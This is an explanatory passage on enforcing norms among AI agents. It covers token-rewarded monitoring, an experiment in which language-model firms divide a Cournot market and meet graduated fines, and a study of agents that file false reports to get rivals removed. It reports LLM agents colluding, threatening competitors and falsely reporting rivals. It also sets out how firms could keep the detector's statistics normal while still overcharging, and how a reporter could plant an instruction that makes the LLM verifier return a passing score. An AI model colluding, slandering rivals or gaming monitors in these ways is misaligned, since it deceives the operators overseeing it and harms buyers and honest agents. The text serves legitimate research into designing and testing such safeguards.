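An agent might submit a bad post on purpose so that a friend can find it and collect the reward. The system in the paper counters this by picking both the checker and the payer at random, so the colluding group is as likely to pay the reward as to receive it.

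A friend could also approve a bad post without checking it. The 2016 paper does not cover this, but in the later version Alechina and colleagues calculate that a group of *m* agents, out of *n* in total, can protect one of its members with probability (*m* − 1)/*n*. As long as this is below β*, slightly more checking makes up for it. With 1,000 agents and β* at 2%, the scheme can handle a group of 20. Against a group of 100, the operator can require two checkers to approve each post, which lowers the probability from 9.9% to just under 1%.

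This calculation may be too optimistic, since only volunteers can become checkers. If half of the other agents have too many tokens to volunteer and the group's members always volunteer, the probability for a group of 20 is about 3.7%, well above the 2% limit.

The agents can also take over the operator's remaining tasks, including keeping the public record of how many tokens each agent has. They compare their records and stop the system if any two differ. No group can then profit from lying about the record, but a single malicious agent can stop the system. To prevent that, the researchers propose protocols that reach agreement as long as fewer than a third of the agents are malicious. If the agents can use cryptographic signatures, the protocols tolerate any number of malicious agents.

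### Newcomers, hoarders and extra names

A volunteer is guaranteed only if the average number of tokens per agent stays below k − (k − 1)/n, where k is the threshold and n is the number of agents. For 1,000 agents and a threshold of five, that limit is 4.996. If the number of agents doubles, the average halves, because newcomers start with no tokens. The operator can then multiply every agent's tokens by the same factor.

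Starting newcomers with no tokens prevents an agent from spending free tokens, leaving and returning for more. But an agent can still gain by registering under several names, because each name gets its own turns to post and can receive other agents' fees even if it never checks anything. In the file-sharing model, Kash and colleagues found that the benefit of each additional name falls quickly, so a moderate registration cost would limit the problem.

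They also studied agents that do not behave as the theory assumes. Altruists, who work without needing payment, have the same effect as adding tokens, and enough of them can make everyone else stop working. Hoarders, who collect tokens for their own sake, have the same effect as removing tokens. An operator that wants to keep the supply just below the crash point must therefore estimate how many altruists and hoarders there are.

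### Violations that nobody can prove

The scheme pays only for proven violations, so a checker gains nothing from a false accusation or from pretending to check, and the institution doesn't need a second level of enforcers to watch the checkers. The scheme depends on proof that everybody accepts and can verify almost instantly. A checker may be able to prove that an image is copyrighted by pointing to the original, but agents can honestly disagree about whether a comment is abusive.

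Without such proof, a checker might reject a post because it dislikes the opinion in it, much as a language-model agent might falsely report a rival. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces the single checker with a randomly chosen committee that decides by majority. A member that votes to reject earns tokens from the post's author if the majority agrees. Any member that votes against the majority loses a token. The payments are set so that an agent that votes without looking at the post loses tokens on average.

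If each member is wrong 10% of the time, a committee of ten approves fewer than one in 2,000 bad posts. Calling the last five members only when fewer than four of the first five agree reduces the average number of checks per post to under 5.5. Every member approving everything is also an equilibrium, but the researchers expect honest voting to prevail because most members want the norm enforced.

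This version needs no deliberate violations, even when agents can choose to break the norm, because authors sometimes submit bad posts by mistake, which gives committees something to find. However, the operator can no longer make errors as rare as it likes, because each additional member costs another α and the committee's total cost must stay below the value of the post.

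## Language-model firms fined for dividing a market

In the simulations of the token scheme, the researchers programmed how every agent behaved. *Institutional AI*, published in January 2026 by Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and eight colleagues, describes an experiment in which language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made the decisions for two competing firms. The experiment compared a written ban on collusion with a system of warnings, fines and suspensions.

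### Two firms and two products

The market follows a model by the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. The researchers took their version from Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (LLM stands for large language model). It has two products, A and B, and the price of each is

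P = 100 − Q / 2

where *Q* is the number of units of that product the two firms make in a round. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50. For firm 2 the costs are the other way round. Neither firm can make more than 100 units a round.

If the firms compete, each makes some of both products. They can also divide the market, with each firm making only its cheaper product and leaving the other to its rival. The formula gives these results for one round:

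| | Units of cheaper product, per firm | Units of dearer product, per firm | Price of each product | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Nash equilibrium) | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Most profitable division | 60 | 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 |

In the short run, each firm has a reason to break the division. Firm 1 could earn an extra $200 in one round by also making 20 units of B, which would cost firm 2 $600. But firm 2 could retaliate by making A, so a firm that cares about later rounds may prefer to stay out of the other's market.

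Lin and colleagues found that language models often divided the market in this way, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each product ended up with a single seller. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73% of its competitive level.

Each agent in the 2026 experiment was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It could see the market's last 30 rounds and kept notes for itself from one round to the next. The researchers used three fast, inexpensive models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in all six possible pairings, three of identical models and three mixed. They ran each pairing 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

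### A ban in the prompt and an institution outside it

Under the first regime, the agents had no rules about competition. Under the second, which the paper calls "Constitutional", every prompt contained a fixed notice prohibiting collusion, market division and restriction of output. The notice described market division as specialising in some products while ceding others to competitors, and warned that regulators might monitor the firms' decisions. Ignoring it carried no sanction. The group expected such a notice to have little effect, since a companion *Institutional AI* paper argues that capable agents may disregard instructions that conflict with their goals.

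The third regime added an institution with three parts. The first is a public file, the manifest, which lists every state a firm can be in, the permitted moves between states, and the sanctions. The researchers call the states and moves together a governance graph. The second part, the Oracle, looks for signs of collusion in the published quantities and market shares. The third, the Controller, imposes only the sanctions listed in the manifest and records each action in a log to which it can only add entries.

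The researchers name AMELI as a forerunner. Like AMELI, the Controller executes a file that a designer wrote beforehand. AMELI uses its file to block messages, but this institution lets a firm in good standing produce any quantities within its capacity. Here, only the enforcer is unable to break the rules. The Oracle is also an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, so an agent cannot argue with it or bribe it.

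The Oracle watches for four signals:

- the firms change their output sharply in the same direction in a single round
- the firms' quantities of a product stay close together for several rounds
- one firm dominates a product
- one firm concentrates on a single product

It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, for the third signal. With two firms, the index runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a single seller. It uses the coefficient of variation (CV) of a firm's output for the fourth. With two products, this is the difference between the two quantities divided by their sum, so it runs from 0 to 1.

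### From a warning to a suspension

The sanctions form a ladder:

| State | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | The firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | Sustained recovery, or a credit |
| Suspended | The firm must produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

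A firm that earned $1,800 in the round would pay $630 at the lowest rate, $1,350 at the next and $1,800 at the highest. For a firm that earned $400, the fine at the lowest rate would come to $140, so it would pay the $200 minimum instead.

A fined firm can earn a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market's structure has recovered. Spending the credit lowers the firm's fine by one level, for example from 75% to 35%. A firm can hold up to three credits, which decay over ten rounds. The institution gives no relief while the HHI is above 0.65.

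Suspension is a form of regimentation because the software sets the firm's output to zero. A suspended firm can't divide the market, but it can't compete either. The researchers made suspension hard to reach. The Controller refused 244 requests because the firms had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row, and it carried out only 12 suspensions.

Each agent's prompt also included a notice every round with its own status, its rival's status, any penalties, and advice on how to recover. In round 5 of one run, for example, a firm learned that it was under review until round 11 and needed one more clean round for relief.

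### What the tiers measure

To compare the regimes, the researchers assigned each run to one of five tiers of collusion, from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how far the HHI and the CV exceed their values under competition, which are about 0.54 and 0.27 in this market. A run is rated severe, for instance, if the CV of the more specialised firm is more than 150% above the competitive value.

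The thresholds are easier to picture if both firms behave alike. Under competition, each puts 64% of its output into its cheaper product. The tiers then begin at these shares:

| Tier | Share of output in the cheaper product |
|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | up to 64% |
| 1, mild | above 64% |
| 2, moderate | above 67% |
| 3, strong | above 74% |
| 4, severe | above 84% |

The institution lowered the tier by more than one step on average, while the written ban barely changed it:

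| | No governance | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Runs at tier 2 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Runs at tier 3 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

No run reached tier 0 under any regime. The reported CVs imply that, without governance, the more specialised firm in a run put an average of 82% of its output into one product. The implied average was 81% under the ban and 67% under the institution, the latter close to the competitive level of 64%.

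All six pairings had a lower mean tier under the institution than under either alternative. If the institution made no difference, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 in 64, or about 3%. This test is more cautious than the paper's comparison of individual runs, because 15 runs with the same models and prompts are not 15 independent pieces of evidence.

The institution had to act often to get this result. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one enforcement action. On average, the first sanction took effect around round 5. Even so, 24.4% of the runs ended at tier 3 or above.

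### Fines or notices?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions alone do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise, whereas declared consequences can change what they do. But unlike the written ban, the institution not only imposed fines but also issued personal notices that changed every round and included the advice "Diversify across commodities". A model that follows instructions well might have diversified because of that advice rather than the fines.

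A notice printed in the appendix suggests that the text may have had an effect separate from the fines. In round 25 of a run with GPT-5 Mini, firm 2 received this notice, which stated that penalties were being applied to its profits at a rate of 100%. The firm had no clean rounds on its record, but it was last penalized in round 11 and had paid nothing for 14 rounds, so the notice sounded harsher than the fines had been.

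By then the firm had paid a total of $3,028. Two firms that kept up the most profitable division of the market for 24 rounds would each earn about $8,500 more than by competing, so penalties of this size would not deter a firm that correctly compared these amounts. The paper states a deterrence condition but does not estimate either side of it for this market.

The experiment needed two more regimes to separate the effects: one with the notices but no fines, and one with fines that the agents saw only as lower profits. While choosing the institution's settings, the researchers varied how prominently the notices presented the fines, but they don't report the results. They chose those settings partly by discarding candidates that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then collected new runs for the published comparison, which is good practice, but they describe no similar search for a better-worded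 ban.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, came closer to separating the two. His firms choose prices instead of quantities, and the model DeepSeek-V3.1 runs both of them. In one treatment, the prompt warns the agents that somebody is monitoring the market, but no penalty exists. In another, the software deducts a penalty that grows with past overcharging, and the agents see only their reduced profits. A third treatment adds a seller that sets its prices at random. The index in the table is 0 at competitive prices and 1 at monopoly prices, and the results are for the prompt that led to the higher prices:

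| Treatment | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning without a penalty | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty without a warning | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty alone therefore seems to work, and the warning alone seems to work less well. With seven runs and one model, the difference between them could easily be smaller than it looks. Garra's penalty also responds to overcharging in every round, so an agent can learn from its profits that high prices don't pay. Learning this from a few fines would be much harder.

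Fines had little effect in a similar pricing game described in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a second copy of the language model, called the Warden, set them. On a scale where competitive profits are 0 and monopoly profits are 1, the firms earned 0.44 without the Warden and 0.39 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The two results may be compatible, because the Warden's fines were a much weaker sanction. The Warden set them at its own discretion and they took only a few percent of profits, while the fines in the Cournot experiment followed a published scale and took 35% to 100% of a round's profit.

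### Does a written ban never work?

The average for the ban combines very different results for different models. The ban lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. The notice described market division so clearly that it may have given some agents the idea, but the paper does not investigate this. The notice also told each agent to maximise its own firm's profit, which an agent could have read as support for specialising in the product its firm made more cheaply.

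Other experiments found that bans can work on some models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion in a pricing game. The Warden's researchers found that a small DeepSeek model raised prices further when told not to collude, and also earned less. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4. The Cournot result is therefore good evidence against relying on this ban with these models, but weaker evidence about bans in general.

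### Passing the test without competing

The institution's detector and the researchers' outcome measure both rely on the HHI and the CV, which describe how the firms divide production but do not depend on how much they produce in total. Firms could therefore keep both statistics at acceptable levels and still overcharge their customers.

Suppose each firm cuts its output of one product from 46.7 to 38.2 units and of the other from 26.7 to 21.8. The proportions are the same as under competition, so the run belongs to tier 0. But total output of each product falls to 60 units, the price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,582 instead of $1,444. Buyers pay the same price as they would under the most profitable division. The Oracle's signals for concentration, specialisation and similar quantities would have the same values as under competition. The signal for simultaneous changes might fire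 while the firms were cutting output, but they could avoid that by taking turns or making the cuts in small steps.

The written ban prohibited restricting output to raise prices, which the institution's notices do not list among the monitored categories. The ban was stricter on this point, although nobody enforced it.

Firms can also stay just inside a threshold. The paper does not give the thresholds at which the Oracle opens a case, but it gives the HHI limit for relief as 0.65. If the firms behave alike, an HHI of 0.65 means putting 77% of output into the cheaper product, which the paper's own scale classes as strong collusion. The specialisation signal may catch such firms, but if its threshold is no stricter, they could return to good standing at tier 3.

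The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and suggest testing for it. They don't report any agent doing so, but their models may not have been capable enough. A more capable model could probably work out how from the notices, which list the monitored categories. Keeping the thresholds secret would make this harder, but would give up the public rule file that the design is meant to provide. Monitoring prices and total output as well would be better. The researchers can calculate the competitive values in a simulation, but a real regulator would have to estimate them without knowing the firms' costs.

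### Severe collusion at low prices

The tiers can also be wrong in the other direction. *Institutional AI* reports that the agents in the original study often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This falls in tier 4 because each firm puts 94% of its output into one product. But the firms together then produce 85 units of each product, which brings the price to $57.50, below the competitive price of $63.33. Each firm earns about $1,438, slightly less than under competition, and buyers are better off.

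The profits in the 2026 paper suggest that something similar may have happened there. Its "profit excess" of 26.63 for ungoverned runs is so large because it compares the two firms' profit over a whole run, $79,829 on average, with their competitive profit for a single round, $2,889. The paper does not specify how many rounds a run lasted, but the notice from round 25 shows that at least one run lasted that long. If all of them did, the ungoverned firms together earned at most $3,193 a round, about 11% more than under competition. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the original study, the firms earned little more than half their competitive profit.

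Under the institution, average profit fell to $66,815 per run, which the researchers attribute to less collusion and to the fines themselves. They report neither prices nor consumer surplus, so it is unclear whether buyers gained. The institution did make firms specialise less, but specialisation has a benefit in this market because each firm concentrates on what it makes more cheaply.

### With only two firms

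With only two firms, it is hard to decide which is at fault. Suppose firm 2 stops making A and produces 60 units of B. Firm 1's most profitable response is to make 60 units of A and 20 of B. That makes it the only seller of A and puts 75% of its output in one product, just above the threshold for tier 3. A sanction would punish firm 1 for firm 2's decision, even though firm 1 is competing as hard as its own interest allows. The researchers set the thresholds to avoid false positives, but they don't report how many occurred.

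Suspending one of two firms leaves a monopoly. If the institution suspends firm 2, firm 1's best choice within its capacity is 55 units of A and 45 of B. The prices rise to $72.50 and $77.50, higher than under the division that the institution is meant to prevent. Firm 1 earns $3,025 a round, so it would profit from its partner's punishment. A larger market could lose one firm for five rounds with less harm.

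The number of firms also affects whether they collude. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Of the three treatments in Garra's experiment, adding a third seller had the largest effect. An operator that can admit more competitors may therefore need fewer fines, although adding a competitor changes the market itself and is harder than issuing a warning.

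The detector would also need new thresholds if there were more firms. If four firms divided two products, two might share A while the other two shared B. Each product's HHI would then be 0.5, which is the lowest possible value with two firms and well within the limit for relief.

No independent replication of the Cournot experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites the experiment's result and points out that such interventions act on collusion while it is forming. The institution was in force from the start of every run, so the experiment does not show whether fines could break up a market division that two firms had long maintained.

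## Language-model agents that report one another to a platform

The institution in the Cournot experiment relied on quantities that both firms had to reveal. On a platform where agents post text, somebody has to read the posts to find violations, and the operator can save work by acting only on posts that other agents report. Ye and Steinhardt tested this arrangement in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026). Their agents receive no tokens for finding violations, but they can still benefit from reporting a competitor, because the report may get it removed.

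### Three kinds of competition

A simulation runs for up to 15 rounds. In each round, every agent writes down its reasoning and takes one action that can earn a reward. It may also send another agent a private message and report any number of agents, giving a reason each time. The software ignores a second report against the same target in the same round. Afterwards the agents learn which of them the platform has removed, but not who reported them.

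In the advertising environment, 16 to 64 agents each write a post promoting a different product. A language model simulates 64 users, each of whom picks a favourite post or abstains, and an agent's reward is the number of users who picked its post. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the norms from Meta's advertising policies, which prohibit deceptive claims and body shaming, among other things.

In the chatbot environment, random pairs of agents answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the agent with more votes scores a win on a public leaderboard. The norms come from OpenAI's policies and require helpful, accurate answers that do not enable harm.

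In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds at most 3,000 fish. An agent may catch up to 100 fish a round, and its reward is its catch. The norms follow a United Nations code of conduct and ask for sustainable fishing and honest reporting. If *P* fish remain after a round's fishing, the stock grows by

0.3 × P × (1 − P / 3,000)

If fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishery collapses and the agents earn nothing more. The stock grows fastest at 1,500 fish, adding 225 a round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. If ten of the 20 took 100 fish every round and the others took none, the fishery would collapse in the fourth round of fishing.

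### How to make a bad agent

Half the agents in each simulation are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad ones by fine-tuning the model Qwen3-Next, which means training the finished model further on a narrower set of examples. The examples were bad advice and insecure code from Wang and colleagues' *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which found that training GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, made it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Training on these examples leads a model to give harmful answers, but doesn't teach it to report competitors. The owner of such an agent might not know that anything is wrong with it.

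The other bad agents have an owner who wants them to misbehave, and each received one of three prompts. The mildest tells the agent to win at all costs and does not mention enforcement. The next suggests that the platform's enforcement could help it remove competitors, and the harshest tells it to use the report tool for that purpose. The good agents in these runs have a friendly prompt that asks them to follow the norms and report violations they see. The four kinds of bad agent and three environments make 12 settings.

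### When every report removes its target

The simplest mechanism, called Naive, removes every reported agent. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed more false reports than accurate ones, and Naive removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the deterrence condition, this makes *q*, the risk to a compliant agent, almost equal to *p*, so the threat of removal gives agents hardly any reason to comply.

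Some bad agents stated their motive in their reasoning. One reported the seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Others sent private messages threatening rivals or asking a third agent to join in reporting someone.

Fine-tuned copies of GPT-OSS-120B behaved in much the same way, so the result does not depend on one model. When Ye and Steinhardt doubled the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, bad agents filed more false reports and good agents filed more accurate ones. Adding competitors made no clear difference.

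The agents' instructions may have influenced the chatbot result. In pilot runs the agents rarely reported anybody, so the researchers added a line asking every agent to think about improving its place on the leaderboard, and about whether its last opponent had broken a norm and deserved a report. Putting these two thoughts together may have given some agents the idea of reporting opponents to improve their own rank. The added line can't be the whole explanation, because good agents read it too and filed few false reports, and the advertising agents did not need this leaderboard hint.

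### Selfish but accurate reports in the fishery

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported real violators, and Naive kept more of the good agents. In the chatbot environment, most of the bad agents' reports were false. The number of violators does not explain the difference, because the language model that labelled violations for the researchers found at least one by 55% of the agents in the fishery and 56% in the chatbot environment.

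The rules of the fishery are a better explanation. Each agent sees how many fish the others caught, and a rival that takes 100 fish leaves much less for everybody else than one that takes 11. An agent trying to remove the rival that hurts it most will therefore report an overfisher, and its report will be accurate even though its motive is selfish. In advertising, the rival that hurts an agent most is the one with the most popular post, and that post may be honest.

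Reporting only works if agents are selective about whom they report. Agents prompted to win at all costs reported almost anybody, and within three rounds their reports had removed most of the agents in the fishery.

### Four ways to filter reports

Ye and Steinhardt then designed four mechanisms that check reports before acting on them. In one, called Checked, a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, verifies each report. It reads the norms, the target's actions in the last three rounds and the reporter's reason, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The platform removes the target only if the score is 1. But the model must check every report, and an agent whose report fails faces no penalty and can try again in the next round.

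Backfire also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This punishes an honest mistake as severely as a lie. If the verifier wrongly rejects one accurate report in ten, a good agent that files five accurate reports has a 41% chance of being removed.

The other two mechanisms reduce a false reporter's influence instead of removing it. In RepVote, each agent has a reputation as a reporter,

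ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where *v* is the number of its reports that the verifier accepted and *f* the number that it rejected. The constants treat a newcomer as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one, so it starts at 2/3. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed this general kind of score for electronic commerce.

A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. When that score reaches 2/3, the platform runs the verifier, updates the reputation of every agent that contributed, and resets the score to zero. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent whose reputation has fallen to 1/2 needs another report to back up its own.

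An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing valid reports with false ones. If it files two valid reports for every false one, its reputation stays around 2/3. One remedy is to count each false report *k* times. EscRepVote raises the penalty with each false report, so the first counts *k* times, the second 2*k* times, and so on.

Suppose a reporter has filed two valid and two false reports, and *k* is 3:

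| Rule | Reputation | In the example | Valid reports needed to offset two false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | (2 + v) / (3 + v + f) | 4/7, or 0.57 | 4 |
| Fixed extra weight | (2 + v) / (3 + v + kf) | 4/11, or 0.36 | 12 |
| EscRepVote | (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)) | 4/14, or 0.29 | 18 |

Two such reporters can together trigger a check under the first two rules, but EscRepVote requires three. The difference between the rules grows as reports accumulate. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its reputation at 2/3 or more with up to 100 false reports under RepVote, 42 with the fixed extra weight, and nine under EscRepVote.

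Escalation is also hard on honest agents. A single rejected report cuts a newcomer's reputation from 2/3 to 1/3, and the agent needs six valid reports to recover. If only eight of 16 agents are violators and others are reporting them too, the agent may never be able to make six. The rejection may also be the verifier's mistake, since a report scored below 1 does not count as valid, even if the score is 0.5, which means "uncertain".

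A persistent liar with a low reputation can still trigger a check. As Ye and Steinhardt describe the rule, suspicion accumulates, so the reporter at 4/14 could trigger one alone by reporting the same target in three rounds. If the verifier rejects that accusation too, the reporter would need four rounds to trigger another check.

### A score for the mechanisms

To compare mechanisms, the researchers track the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that the platform has removed by each round. These shares correspond roughly to *p* and *q*. Plotting the first against the second gives a curve that starts at zero. The normalized AUC (area under the curve) is the area under that curve divided by the area under the diagonal over the same range. A mechanism that removed agents at random would follow the diagonal and score 1.

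For example, suppose a mechanism removes violators and compliant agents at steady rates until 60% of the violators and 20% of the compliant agents are gone. The area under its line is 0.06 and the area under the diagonal is 0.02, so it scores 3. A mechanism that ends at 6% and 2% also scores 3, although it deters far less. To deter a violation that gains an agent 100, the agent must lose at least 250 if removed under the first mechanism and 2,500 under the second. The score measures how well a mechanism picks its targets, but a mechanism can score high and still leave most violators in place.

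These are the averages over eight runs:

| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising, abuse suggested | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising, abuse ordered | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
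| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, abuse suggested | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, abuse ordered | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, abuse suggested | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
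| Fishery, abuse ordered | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote comes first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scores below 1.77. Backfire comes first in five settings, more than any other mechanism, but it has the worst score in the table, 0.72, which is below chance.

All five of Backfire's wins are in settings where the prompt suggested or ordered abuse. Backfire catches bad agents through their own false reports, so it works best when they file many. When they file fewer, good agents who reported by mistake make up a larger share of those removed. EscRepVote removes a bad agent only when another agent reports it and the verifier agrees. This can take longer, but it does not remove honest agents for mistaken reports. An operator who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

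The smaller differences in the table probably mean little. Against chatbots told to win, the same version of EscRepVote scored 3.93 in the table but 3.13 in a separate analysis with four runs per setting. A gap as large as the one between 1.83 and 6.83 is more convincing. The separate analysis also tried other values of *k*, and the default of 3 did best in six of nine settings. The researchers attribute the exceptions to chance.

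Reputation was also supposed to reduce the amount of checking. The verifier processed less text under EscRepVote than under Checked in eight of the 12 settings, with totals ranging from 63% to 171% of Checked's. Under Backfire, it processed less than under Checked in nine settings, with totals ranging from 14% to 197%. In the fishery, it processed more text under EscRepVote than under Checked in three of the four settings, and more than under Backfire in all four. This may be because the totals cover a whole simulation, and a mechanism that keeps more agents in the game leaves more of them to file reports.

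### Penalties that the agents did not know about

Ye and Steinhardt expect Backfire to deter agents from flooding the platform with reports. Their experiment can't really test this. Agents learn from their instructions that a report may get its target banned, but not that they can lose their own place or influence by filing a false one. They also don't learn which reports the verifier rejected.

The scores therefore measure how well each mechanism filters reports from agents that have little reason to change their behaviour. If the agents knew the rules, Backfire might do better because liars would make fewer false reports, or worse because a good agent would risk removal by reporting and gain little even if the report was correct.

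The platform could also limit false reports without judging whether each report is true, for instance by accepting only one report per agent per round. This would be a small change, since the simulated platforms already block duplicate reports, but an honest agent that saw three violations could report only one.

### Who counts as a violator

The scores also depend on GPT-5 mini's classification, after each simulation, of which agents had actually broken a norm. It processed every agent's output in blocks of three rounds, and one clear violation in any round made the agent a violator for the whole run. Unlike the small verifier, it had access to the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so an agent that planned a deception but posted nothing objectionable could count as a violator that the mechanism had missed.

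The researchers compared these labels with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The labels matched for 89% of agents in advertising, 81% in the chatbot environment and 82% in the fishery. GPT-5 mini missed between 20% and 24% of the agents that GPT-5.4 labeled as violators, so Ye and Steinhardt call their violation rates conservative. The number of false reports may be too high, because an accurate report of a violation that GPT-5 mini missed would be counted as false. Both judges are language models, so they may also share some mistakes.

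The division into good and bad agents is also rough. GPT-5.4 found violations by 335 of the 480 agents in the fishery. If half of the 480 were bad, at least 95 of the 240 good agents had also broken a norm. Real agents might be honest towards customers but dishonest about rivals. The advertising norms do not mention reports, so an agent whose only misconduct is false reporting seems to count as compliant, and Backfire's score would fall if it removed that agent.

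### Removal, warnings and new names

The five mechanisms sanction violators only by removing them, whereas the Cournot institution began with warnings and graduated fines. A wrongly removed agent loses everything it could still have earned. Ye and Steinhardt suggest milder sanctions, such as temporary suspensions or reduced visibility, which would make mistakes less harmful but violations more attractive.

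An article of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, requires online platforms to stop processing a person's notices for a reasonable period, after a warning, if that person frequently files manifestly unfounded ones. EscRepVote also discounts such reporters, but it gives no warning and its penalty never expires, so a fine-tuned agent would still be penalized for its old false reports after its owner had repaired it.

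A platform can give old evidence less weight. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform where agents rate tools, data sources and one another, and where the weight of a rating halves every three days. Applying the same decay to evidence about reporters would help the repaired agent, but a liar could also regain its influence by waiting.

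A liar could recover its reputation faster by changing its name. The reporter with a reputation of 4/14 would start again at 2/3. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) find in an economic model that reputation restrains an agent less when a new identity is easy to get and a good reputation is quick to rebuild. EscRepVote gives newcomers the full 2/3 at once, so a renamed agent has nothing to rebuild. The simulations don't cover this case because removed agents cannot return. Starting newcomers at 1/3 would remove most of the advantage of changing names, but an honest newcomer could then no longer trigger a check with a single report.

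### The verifier as a target

Chard and colleagues' simulations suggest how much EscRepVote depends on its verifier. Some of their agents gave every other agent the lowest rating. While these slanderers were a minority, honest agents almost never ended up with a bad reputation, but as the slanderers approached half the population, nearly all honest agents did. Ye and Steinhardt's populations are half bad from the start, yet EscRepVote beats chance in every setting because it uses reports only to choose which agents to check and leaves the decision to remove an agent to the verifier.

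That gives bad agents a reason to attack the verifier, but the experiments did not test such attacks. The verifier's prompt includes the reporter's reason word for word, so a reporter could write an instruction to return a score of 1 instead of describing the violation. An advertiser could likewise hide an instruction in its posts for the verifier to find them harmless. Chard and colleagues cite research showing that short embedded phrases can steer language models that act as judges, and they instruct their own judge to give the lowest rating to any content meant to do this.

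A successful attack would also corrupt the reputations, because each false report the verifier accepted would count as valid and raise the liar's reputation. Three such reports would raise a newcomer's reputation from 2/3 to 5/6 and remove three of its competitors.

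## Language-model agents whose invalid actions are refused

Agents can try to deceive a language model that judges what they write. They have less opportunity to deceive an ordinary program that compares each attempted action with a record of the facts and refuses any that does not fit. *Where Reliability Lives*, a preprint by Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), tested such a program in a simulated settlement. AMELI's designers had argued from its construction that its guarantees held for every kind of agent. Marsden and colleagues tested a similar claim experimentally by keeping the rules fixed, changing the agents, and counting what the institution accepted.

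### A mining settlement with a single ledger

Copperhollow is a simulated mining settlement in which physical events are deterministic. For example, a mine face collapses when the load on its supports passes a threshold. In the main experiments, five agents have standing duties to draw water, dig ore, haul it and deposit it.

An agent acts by submitting an attempt to the institution, which checks it against the current state of the world. If the attempt is valid, the institution adds it to a ledger, a record that nobody can alter and that counts as the settlement's only history. Otherwise it refuses the attempt and returns a code for the reason, such as "already at destination" when an agent tries to haul a load that has already been delivered. Like AMELI's governors, the institution ignores what an agent believes or intends.

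The original agents are conventional programs, not language models. Each has its own store of beliefs, but two parts of the design are missing. An agent ignores where the relevant belief came from when it chooses an action, and it does not learn from refusals.

Before the experiments, the researchers named five properties that the institution should preserve:

- There is only one accepted history.
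- Every invalid attempt meets a refusal with a machine-readable reason.
- An agent's duties can be recovered from the institution's records alone.
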